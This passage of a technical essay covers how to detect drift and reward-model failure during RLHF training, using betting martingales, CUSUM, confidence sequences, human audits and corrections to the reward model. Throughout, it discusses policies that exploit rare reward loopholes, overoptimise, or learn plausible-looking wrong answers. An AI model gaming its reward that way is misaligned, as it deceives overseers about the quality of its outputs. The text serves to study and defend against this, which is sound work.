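where η is the stake. A positive η bets on high scores and a negative one on low scores. With η = 1, a rank of 0.8 turns a wealth of 1 into 1.3, and a rank of 0.3 on the next score reduces it to 1.04. If nothing has changed and the reference is exact, ranks average 0.5, so the multiplier averages 1 for any stake chosen before the score arrives. The wealth is then a test martingale.

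The 1% bound used for the ideal detector is a case of Ville's inequality, by which the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This holds because no rule for leaving a fair game can raise the bettor's average wealth above its starting value of 1. If the bettor stopped on reaching 100 and did so more than 1% of the time, the average would exceed 1.

Betting on ranks loses little information. For small shifts in normal scores, the best stakes gain about 95% as much log evidence as the exact likelihood ratio, which would delay the ideal detector by about one step. The size of the stake matters much more. If ranks exceed 0.5 by Δ on average, each bet gains roughly ηΔ − η²/24 in log wealth, where η is the stake, so the best stake is 12Δ and stakes above 24Δ lose. In the running example, a bettor who always staked 1 on individual responses would lose wealth on average until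 about step 240, even while betting in the right direction. Prinster and colleagues divide the wealth among stakes of −1, 0 and 1 and move it between them to avoid committing to one stake.

### Three recent betting methods

The conditional conformal test martingale, the fixed-reference method of Shaer and colleagues, adjusts its stake after each observation using the online Newton step, which divides each adjustment by a running total of past squared gradients. After a long quiet period that total is large, so new observations barely move the stake.

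Liu and colleagues, in their paper on shifts at unknown times, measured how detection delay depends on when the shift occurs. In simulations with 1,000 reference scores and a jump of one standard deviation in the mean, the conditional martingale had a median delay of 24 observations when the jump came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 unchanged observations. The median log wealth just before the later jump was still between −1 and 0, so lost wealth was not the main cause of the longer delay.

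Their own method divides the initial wealth among an infinite series of bettors, one for each possible starting time. Each bettor holds cash until its starting time and ignores earlier scores when it begins to bet. It uses a universal portfolio, which averages over all constant stakes and gives more weight to those that would have earned more so far. Because the bettors share one unit of initial wealth, their total wealth remains a valid test martingale.

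However, bettors that start late receive little money. The first bettor gets about 37% of the money, a penalty of 1 nat of evidence, while the one that starts after 4,000 observations gets so little that it must make up about 13 nats. This penalty grows only with the logarithm of the waiting time, and Liu and colleagues prove that some logarithmic penalty is unavoidable for any detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the simulation above, the portfolio's median delay rose from 22 to 54. After 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged observations, the portfolio detected shifts two to five times as fast as the conditional martingale, both in simulations and on artificially corrupted photographs.

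In the predictive rank martingale of Kuang and Xia, the bettor's payoff is the rank minus the average predicted by their formula for the next rank, so it reacts to scores that are consistently too high or too low. A second version uses the rank's distance from the middle rank, so it can detect a policy whose scores spread out in both directions while their average stays the same. In simulations of three such symmetric changes, the rank version, the conditional martingale and the growing pool detected almost nothing within 1,000 observations, but the distance version detected nearly every change. Splitting the wealth equally between the two versions reduces log wealth by at most log 2, or 0.7 nats, compared with putting it all on the better one.

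Kuang and Xia's method also slows down after a quiet period, because it too uses the online Newton step to set its stake. For a jump of two standard deviations, the time to reach an 80% chance of detection rose from 11 observations when the jump came at the start to 113 when it came after 4,000 unchanged observations. The restarting portfolio's median delay in the same setting was 30. A median is a lower bar than an 80% chance of detection, but that difference isn't enough to explain the gap.

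Their paper also reports a serious problem with tied scores. They ran the released code for the conditional martingale on an unchanging stream of fair coin flips, scored 0 or 1, and it raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs. The code ranks each score by the share of reference scores at or below it, so 0s get a rank near 0.5 and 1s get a rank of 1. The average rank is then about 0.75 instead of 0.5. Kuang and Xia's method breaks ties at random and raised false alarms in 3.4% of runs. Anyone monitoring pass-or-fail results or whole-number grades should check how the detector handles ties.

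### Delays under a linear rise

Both papers also tested linear drift, with the mean rising by 0.015, 0.03 or 0.05 standard deviations per observation and a 5% limit on false alarms. The table gives the results when drift began immediately. Liu and colleagues used 2,000 reference scores and reported medians, while Kuang and Xia used 1,000 and reported the time to an 80% chance of detection. The ideal column gives the step at which expected log evidence reaches ln 20 for a detector that knows the slope and the reference exactly.

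| Method | Measure | Slope 0.015 | Slope 0.03 | Slope 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal detector | Expected evidence | 43 | 27 | 19 |
| Restarting portfolio | Median | 65 | 41 | 31 |
| Conditional martingale | Median | 64 | 43 | 33 |
| Growing pool | Median | 67 | 47 | 38 |
| Predictive ranks | 80% chance | 68 | 44 | 33 |
| Conditional martingale | 80% chance | 77 | 49 | 37 |
| Growing pool | 80% chance | 76 | 52 | 40 |

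The betting methods took roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long as the ideal. Making the slope 3.3 times as steep about halved the delays, close to the 2.2-fold reduction that the two-thirds rule predicts.

If each observation is a batch mean instead of a single response, the shallowest of these slopes is only 1.5 times as steep as the running example's. The portfolio detects that slope in 65 steps, so by the two-thirds rule it would detect the running example's drift in about 85, not much later than a well-chosen CUSUM.

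That estimate requires 2,000 reference batches, or 512,000 responses. Grouping responses into batches doesn't reduce the number of reference responses needed, because it widens the confidence band by the same factor as it magnifies the drift. But using batch means greatly reduces the portfolio's computation, which grows slightly faster than the square of the number of readings. In the running example, there are 400 batch means to process instead of 102,400 individual responses.

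The portfolio's main advantage is that it detects drift sooner when a score stays flat for a long time and then moves, as the frequency of a rare exploit might. After 4,000 unchanged observations, the portfolio took 88 observations to detect the slowest simulated drift, and the conditional martingale took 179. This advantage may matter little in training, because the policy starts moving at the first update. When the simulated drift began immediately or after 200 observations, the two methods' median delays were within two observations of each other. The choice of reading also determines how much a detector that adapts slowly is delayed, since 60 training steps without drift produce 60 batch means but 15,360 single responses.

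### Continuous movement

The portfolio's bound on average delay assumes one change, after which scores are independent draws from a fixed new distribution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly cover gradual or recurring changes. The bound therefore can't be used to predict when an alarm will come in a run where every batch has a different distribution.

Part of the theory does carry over. For any sequence of ranks, the log wealth is at least that of the best constant stake from any chosen starting time, minus a penalty for starting late and a logarithmic penalty for learning the stake. A constant stake suits linear drift well. For small shifts in normally distributed readings, a constant stake that starts a third of the way through the drift collects 8/9 of the evidence that a perfectly adjusted stake would, and one that starts at the beginning collects 3/4. With the running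 example's batch means, an exactly known reference and a 1% limit, this guarantee puts the expected log wealth above ln 100 by about step 110.

In the simulations, too, constant stakes were not the main obstacle. Liu and colleagues compared the portfolio with a bettor that used the best constant stake for the whole period after the change. Under drift, this bettor was sometimes slower than the portfolio, taking a median of 76 observations at the slowest slope against the portfolio's 65. Its stake was too aggressive for the small shifts at the start, while the portfolio increased its bets as the evidence grew.

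A drift that reverses would be harder to detect. If the scores rise for 100 steps and then return to their starting level, a test with a constant stake loses part of its earlier gains. This could happen when a behaviour appears and another then displaces it. An alarm raised before the reversal remains valid, but a plot of the final wealth could miss the episode, so developers should also record the highest wealth reached.

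### Batches linked by training

The responses sampled at one training step determine the update, and therefore the policy that produces the next batch. This dependence does not by itself cause false alarms. If prompts are drawn at random and the policy is not changing, each batch is a fresh sample regardless of what came before. The proof for the conditional martingale allows earlier batches to influence the policy in any way, as long as the next rank's average, given everything so far, stays within the allowance for the reference's error.

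The same argument suggests a way to tolerate some movement. If developers widen the allowance by a further 0.05, the guarantee also covers a policy whose average rank never moves more than 0.05 from where it started. Kuang and Xia's guarantee would not extend in this way, because their prediction for the next rank requires all the scores to come from one distribution, and even harmless movement violates that.

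Related prompts are a bigger problem. If neighbouring batches cover related topics, their scores can be correlated even when the policy stays the same. Suppose the means of neighbouring batches have a correlation of 0.2, and this is multiplied by 0.2 for each further step between batches. The CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 15.9 would then have an average run length of under 4,000 steps instead of 40,000. Shuffling the prompts removes this source of correlation, and replaying the run's prompts through the unchanged starting model would show whether any correlation remains.

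Training can also influence when a change occurs. For example, a policy may begin to exploit a loophole because it happened to sample the exploit in one batch. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, points out that some standard measures of delay assume that the time of the change is independent of earlier observations. Lorden's measure, under which CUSUM is optimal, allows for such dependence by taking the worst case over all possible histories. The optimality result still assumes an abrupt change between two known distributions, which is rare in training. Moustakides also warns that simulations with an arbitrarily chosen change time favour detectors designed for the same assumption about timing, which is another reason to test on recorded runs.

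### Adapting to mild shifts

*WATCH* is also meant to adapt to harmless changes while still detecting harmful ones. Prinster and colleagues monitor a model that predicts labels from inputs, such as the risk of sepsis from a patient's records. One martingale tracks only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the system starts reweighting the reference data to resemble the new inputs. A second martingale then tests whether the model's errors are unusual compared with the reweighted data.

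In simulated examples, a mild shift towards younger patients, who were well represented in the reference data, caused no alarm. A shift to patients much older than any in the data did cause one, because reweighting could not make up for the missing cases. A change in how risk depended on age also raised an alarm, and the lack of any shift in the inputs pointed to the cause.

For a policy in training, the responses would be the inputs and human judgements of them would be the labels, so the second martingale would need a steady supply of new judgements. The weights would be unusually easy to obtain, because developers can calculate the ratio of each reference response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model, whereas a hospital has to estimate such ratios from data.

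But the weights become useless once the policy has moved far. If the log-weights are normally distributed, n reference responses are worth only about

n · exp(−2·KL)

equally weighted ones. At a divergence of 2 nats, 18,400 responses from the starting model are worth about 340. At 4 nats they are worth about six, and at 8 nats the weighted sample contains essentially no information about the current policy.

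## What an alarm says about the reward

A drift alarm means the policy's outputs have changed, but successful training changes them too. To find out whether the reward model still works on the new outputs, developers need independent judgements of some of them. An alarm can help developers decide when to collect those judgements.

### Four cases

| | Reward model as accurate as before | Reward model less accurate |
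|---|---|---|
| Outputs have visibly moved | The policy has learned something useful, and the alarm reports progress | The policy has left the validated region, and the alarm is right to cause concern |
| Outputs have not visibly moved | Training has had little effect so far | The policy has found a rare exploit, or has changed in a way the score doesn't measure |

Suppose the reward becomes unreliable in one run out of five. A detector raises an alarm in 90% of those runs, but also in 80% of the others, because the policy's outputs drift in those runs too. After an alarm, the chance that the reward has failed is 22%, barely above the 20% rate across all runs, so an alarm is weak evidence of failure even though the detector catches most failures. Without an alarm, the chance is 11%.

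A policy can keep improving even as its reward model becomes less accurate. In the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, true quality rises before it falls. While it is rising, a reward model can overstate the gains and still be worth training on, so developers should decide in advance how much error they will accept.

### Harmless and harmful drift can look alike

Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They simulated a classifier for two overlapping classes, designed for data with 25% of examples in class 1. It made more mistakes on class 1, so its error rate rose with that class's share. The share rose slowly from 10% to 45% in a harmless stream and from 50% to 85% in a harmful one. Their formula gives an average error rate of about 13% in the harmless stream, the same as on the original data,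 and 24% in the harmful one.

They then ran conformal test martingales with a growing pool on both streams. The martingales behaved similarly on both, even though their scores used the true labels, probably because both streams changed by the same amount, 35 percentage points in the class share and about 9 in the error rate. A growing pool contains only the stream itself, so it can't show that the harmful stream had a high error rate from the start.

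A fixed reference from the original data would probably have separated these two streams, because the scores reflected the classifier's mistakes. But most drift scores for a policy use no labels, so even with a fixed reference they measure distance from that reference rather than error.

How far the data has moved can be a poor guide to how much harm the change does. When Podkopaev and Ramdas altered pictures of handwritten digits, shifting the digits hurt the classifier's performance most, although to a person it looked like the mildest change. They also added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful.

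### Tracking error with a confidence sequence

Their alternative is to test for an increase in error directly:

1. Label a sample of the original data and calculate an upper confidence bound, U, on the error rate.
2. As labels for new data arrive, update a lower confidence bound, L(t), on the average error so far.
3. Raise an alarm when L(t) exceeds U plus a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

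L(t) comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability, however often anyone checks them. If U and the sequence each have at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The bound for drifting data allows any kind of drift and allows earlier observations to influence later ones, which matters in training. For a reward model, an error would be a comparison in which it prefers the response a person rejected.

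In a simulation where the share of class 1 rose from 25% to 85% in steps, the test consistently detected the harm. But L(t) concerns the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent failure. Suppose a reward model's error rate jumps from 10% to 30% at step 300. With equal numbers of labels at every step, the average doesn't reach 15% until step 400, even with enough labels to eliminate sampling error. Developers can restart the test after each successful check if they divide the false-alarm allowance among the restarts.

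Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of human labels by adding judgements from another model. Their estimate of the error rate is

η × (error rate by the model's labels, on unlabelled data) + (error rate by human labels − η × error rate by the model's labels, on the human-labelled sample),

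where η sets how much weight the model's judgements get. Suppose η is 1 and an AI judge finds the reward model wrong in 15% of 2,000 comparisons. On 200 others, people find it wrong in 22% and the AI judge in 16%. The estimate is 15 + 22 − 16 = 21%.

The estimate is unbiased even if the AI judge is poor, provided that developers choose η before seeing the new data. A poor judge just saves fewer human labels. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.7 with human verdicts and unlabelled comparisons are plentiful, the best η roughly halves the number of human labels needed. A judge that shares the reward model's blind spots would save far fewer labels.

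Other methods use no new labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a separate model to estimate errors and monitors those estimates. Zhang and colleagues object that the guarantees of label-free methods depend on assumptions that are hard to validate. In reinforcement learning, the policy would also move away from the data the error estimator was trained on.

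### High reward with almost no drift

The reward can also mislead while the policy hardly moves. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as

U = V + X,

where V is the true quality of a response and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. They prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean, some policy achieves any average reward, however high, at a KL divergence as close to zero as desired.

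The proof uses a policy that produces extremely well-rewarded responses slightly more often than the starting model does. Suppose that a share 1/x³ of the starting model's responses has a reward above x, for every x of at least 1, so that one response in a billion has a reward above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses once in a thousand attempts has an average reward about 1.5 higher, or 1.7 standard deviations, at a divergence of only 0.013 nats. If rewards were normally distributed, a gain of 1.7 standard deviations would require at least 1.5 nats. Fewer than a quarter of the policy's batches of 256 responses would contain one with a reward above 1,000.

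The higher reward is worthless only if the heavy tail comes from the error X and the true quality V is light-tailed. A very small divergence then leaves average quality close to that of the starting model. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow under the usual penalty. They also prove that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the quality of the best policy rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

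Their tests of two open reward models mostly suggested light tails. Rewards for 16,000 responses from a chat model were approximately normal, and a search for token sequences with high rewards found nothing that would allow this kind of failure. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would have raised the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and other reward models may have heavier tails.

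A reward model whose errors have light tails can still be unsafe, because the assumption that those errors are independent of true quality probably fails in practice. Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually fell, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors also tend to be worse. Developers can at least plot the highest rewards in each batch next to the average. If a few responses account for most of a rise in the average, those responses are worth reading.

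### Auditing current outputs

An audit compares the reward model with human judgement on the current policy's responses. The sample should be random, because responses a detector has flagged don't represent the rest. A batch in the running example might cover only 32 prompts, so it is better to save the checkpoint and generate two responses to each of several hundred prompts from the training mix.

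Labellers should follow the same instructions as those who judged the original comparisons, without knowing the rewards or the training step. Technical responses may need experts with time to check them, since a policy can learn to write wrong answers that look right. Including some old comparisons also helps developers avoid mistaking a stricter group of labellers for a worse reward model.

Even a perfect reward model would disagree with some labels, because labellers make mistakes. The labellers in Wang and colleagues' study agreed with one another 85% of the time. If two labellers make independent mistakes at equal rates on a yes-or-no question, this means each is wrong about 8% of the time, so a perfect reward model would match a single labeller only about 92% of the time. The right baseline is therefore the reward model's agreement with labellers on the starting model's responses.

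Human comparisons between two responses from the current policy show whether the reward model can still rank the options that the next update will choose between. The reward model's accuracy on these pairs may fall simply because the policy has become less varied and the two responses are nearly equal in quality. Comparisons between the current policy's responses and the starting model's show whether past gains were real. By the formula that Stiennon and colleagues used, a reward lead of 2 predicts that people will prefer the current response 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, the reward overstates the improvement.

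Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe sample size. With n independent comparisons, the true accuracy is, with probability of at least 1 − δ, no lower than

measured accuracy − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, n is ln 20/(2 × 0.05²), or about 600. This is enough for a one-sided bound that is checked once. At an accuracy of 80%, the normal approximation would need about 173 labels, but it doesn't guarantee 95% confidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the observed variance, which were much tighter than Hoeffding's in their simulations.

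Comparing the result with a baseline takes more labels, because the baseline is uncertain too. If the two bounds share the 5% error allowance, each needs about 740 labels for a 5-point margin. With a further tolerance of 5 points, the measured accuracy would have to fall by more than 15 points before the test raised an alarm.

Repeated audits also need stricter bounds. If ten audits share an overall error limit of 5%, each can use a limit of 0.5%, which requires about 1,060 new comparisons per audit. Pooling the labels from all ten would save effort, but it would measure average accuracy over the run instead of accuracy on current responses.

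A random audit can easily miss a rare exploit. If 0.1% of responses contain it, an audit of 600 comparisons (1,200 responses) has a 30% chance of including no example. Developers can also look for such exploits by reading the responses with the highest rewards. Over 100 steps of the running example, the policy would produce about 26 exploit responses among 25,600. If the exploit earned the highest rewards, reading the top 50 would probably reveal all of them. Responses chosen this way should not count towards the accuracy estimate, because they aren't a random sample.

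### When to spend the labels

Drift alarms can direct audits to the runs that are drifting fastest. With the CUSUM described earlier (k = 0.25 and h = 15.9) and an accurate reference, the running example would raise an alarm after about 81 steps. If every audit passed and developers renewed the reference each time, they would audit roughly every 81 steps and use 2,400 labels across four audits of 600 each. They would audit a run drifting twice as fast about every 52 steps. A fixed schedule would work just as well for steady drift at a known speed.

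A run drifting at a tenth of the speed might reach step 400 without an audit. That saves labels if the reward is still accurate, but a policy with a rare exploit could drift this slowly too. If developers audit only after alarms, they never learn how often the reward fails without one, so they can't estimate how many failures the detector misses.

Part of the budget should therefore go to labels collected whether or not there is an alarm. Labeling three random comparisons per step would take 1,200 labels over the running example and could supply the confidence sequence described above. Zhang and colleagues' method requires some human labels in every monitoring round. The rest of the budget can go to larger audits after alarms.

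### After a failed audit

Pausing the run gives people time to finish an audit before the policy changes further. If the policy passes, training can continue with a new reference. If it fails, developers can stop training and keep the last checkpoint that passed, which may be the best choice when that checkpoint is already good enough.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint and training on the same reward only postpones the problem. In the log-odds example above, going back from step 79 to step 60 lowers the behaviour's share from 5% to 2%, but after 78 more steps the share would reach 50%. Developers therefore need to change the reward as well.

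The most direct way to update the reward model is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain it on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this with small models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the preference labels instead of people, and each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

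Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than alternatives such as using only the newest comparisons. Keeping the older comparisons makes sense if developers go back to an earlier checkpoint, since the policy will produce similar responses again. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, though it discards what the policy has learned. Policies that started from later checkpoints often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. These results come from simulated labels and a 410-million-parameter policy, but they are a reason to be wary of continuing from a checkpoint that failed its audit.

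### Reweighting the old comparisons

If new judgements are too expensive, developers can try reusing the old ones. In off-policy corrected reward modelling, Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model with more weight on comparisons between responses that the current policy would be likely to produce.

Once the policy moves, the ordinary reward model is statistically inconsistent, meaning that more comparisons of the starting model's responses don't correct it. Suppose that 90% of the starting model's comparisons involve short answers and 10% involve long ones. People prefer the more detailed answer in 80% of the short comparisons but only 30% of the long ones. A simple reward model can learn just one rule, either "more detail is better" or "less detail is better". On the starting model's comparisons, "more detail is better" is right 75% of the time, so training will choose it no matter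 how much data there is. If the policy later produces 10% short comparisons and 90% long ones, that rule is right only 35% of the time, and the update tends to favour the responses people like less.

The correction multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training loss by

w = [π(A|x) · π(B|x)] / [ρ(A|x) · ρ(B|x)],

where π is the current policy, ρ is the starting model, and A and B are the two responses. In the example, short comparisons get a weight of 1/9 and long ones a weight of 9. The weighted accuracy of "more detail" is then 35%, so training chooses "less detail", which is right 65% of the time.

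The method needs the probability of every response under both models, and the old data must contain responses like the new ones. Language models give every response some probability, so the weights always exist, but reweighting cannot help if the dataset has no long answers. The proven error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. Because each comparison contains two responses, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of exp(−4·KL), compared with exp(−2·KL) for *WATCH*. At a KL of 2 nats, 100,000 comparisons would give an effective sample size of about 34.

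To control this, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair 10²⁰ times as probable under the current policy would get a weight of only about 1.05. They retrained the reward model between stages of policy training and also moved the anchor of the KL penalty. The table shows how often another, larger reward model scored the policy's response higher than the reference response.

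| Policy and task | Ordinary training | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

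The full method improved on ordinary training in every row, but only the top row is an average over several seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, the share rose from 57.0% to 70.4% with three stages.

The reweighting may contribute little to these gains. In the earlier single-seed test, the full method with two stages reached 68.6%, only 1.1 points more than moving the anchor alone. That is less than the variation between seeds in the top row, which was nearly 3 points. Such a small difference isn't surprising when the weights are this flat. The results support training in stages with a new anchor more strongly than they support the theory of reweighting.

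### Aligning old and new responses

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes a different correction, called DIAL. It trains the reward model on labelled comparisons from a source, such as the starting model, and unlabelled responses from a target, such as the current policy. An extra output, the critic, learns to tell the source and target representations apart. The rest of the network learns to make this harder while still predicting the labelled preferences. If this succeeds, the reward model treats the target responses much like the source ones.

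The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Unlike the weights in off-policy correction, this distance is still informative when the two sets of responses don't overlap. DIAL also doesn't need the probabilities of the responses.

Alignment was a good substitute for labels when the content stayed the same, but a poor one when the task changed. When Wu and Choudhury trained on English comparisons and tested on translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese, alignment raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%, about the same as training on labels in those languages. When they trained on short fragments of arguments and tested on whole essays, it raised the rank correlation with human grades from 0.51 to only 0.56, while training on labelled essays reached 0.86.

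They also tried DIAL during reinforcement learning, on 227 borderline prompts that a model should either answer or refuse. After each pass through the prompts, they sampled one response per prompt from the updated policy and realigned the reward model. The policy improved faster than with an unchanged reward model and did better on held-out prompts, across three seeds. The result is encouraging, but the test was much smaller and simpler than a typical training run.

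The main risk is that alignment matches the wrong responses. Wu and Choudhury give the example of finding the odd one out among foods. If the labelled lists have a vegetable among fruits and the new lists have a fruit among vegetables, the network can align the two sets and still learn the false rule "not fruit". If a policy has learned to pad its answers, DIAL could similarly align the padded answers with the detailed answers that people preferred, and so preserve the error it was supposed to correct.

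Alignment also interferes with monitoring. It trains the reward model to give old and new responses similar representations, so a drift score such as MOP would fall when calculated from those representations, even if the policy had not moved back. The detector should use a separate model that alignment doesn't change.

Neither DIAL nor reweighting adds information about what people think of the new responses. If the policy has found an exploit unlike anything in the old comparisons, both methods can only extrapolate its value from responses that people judged for other reasons. A corrected reward model therefore needs its own audit, with new labels, before training resumes.
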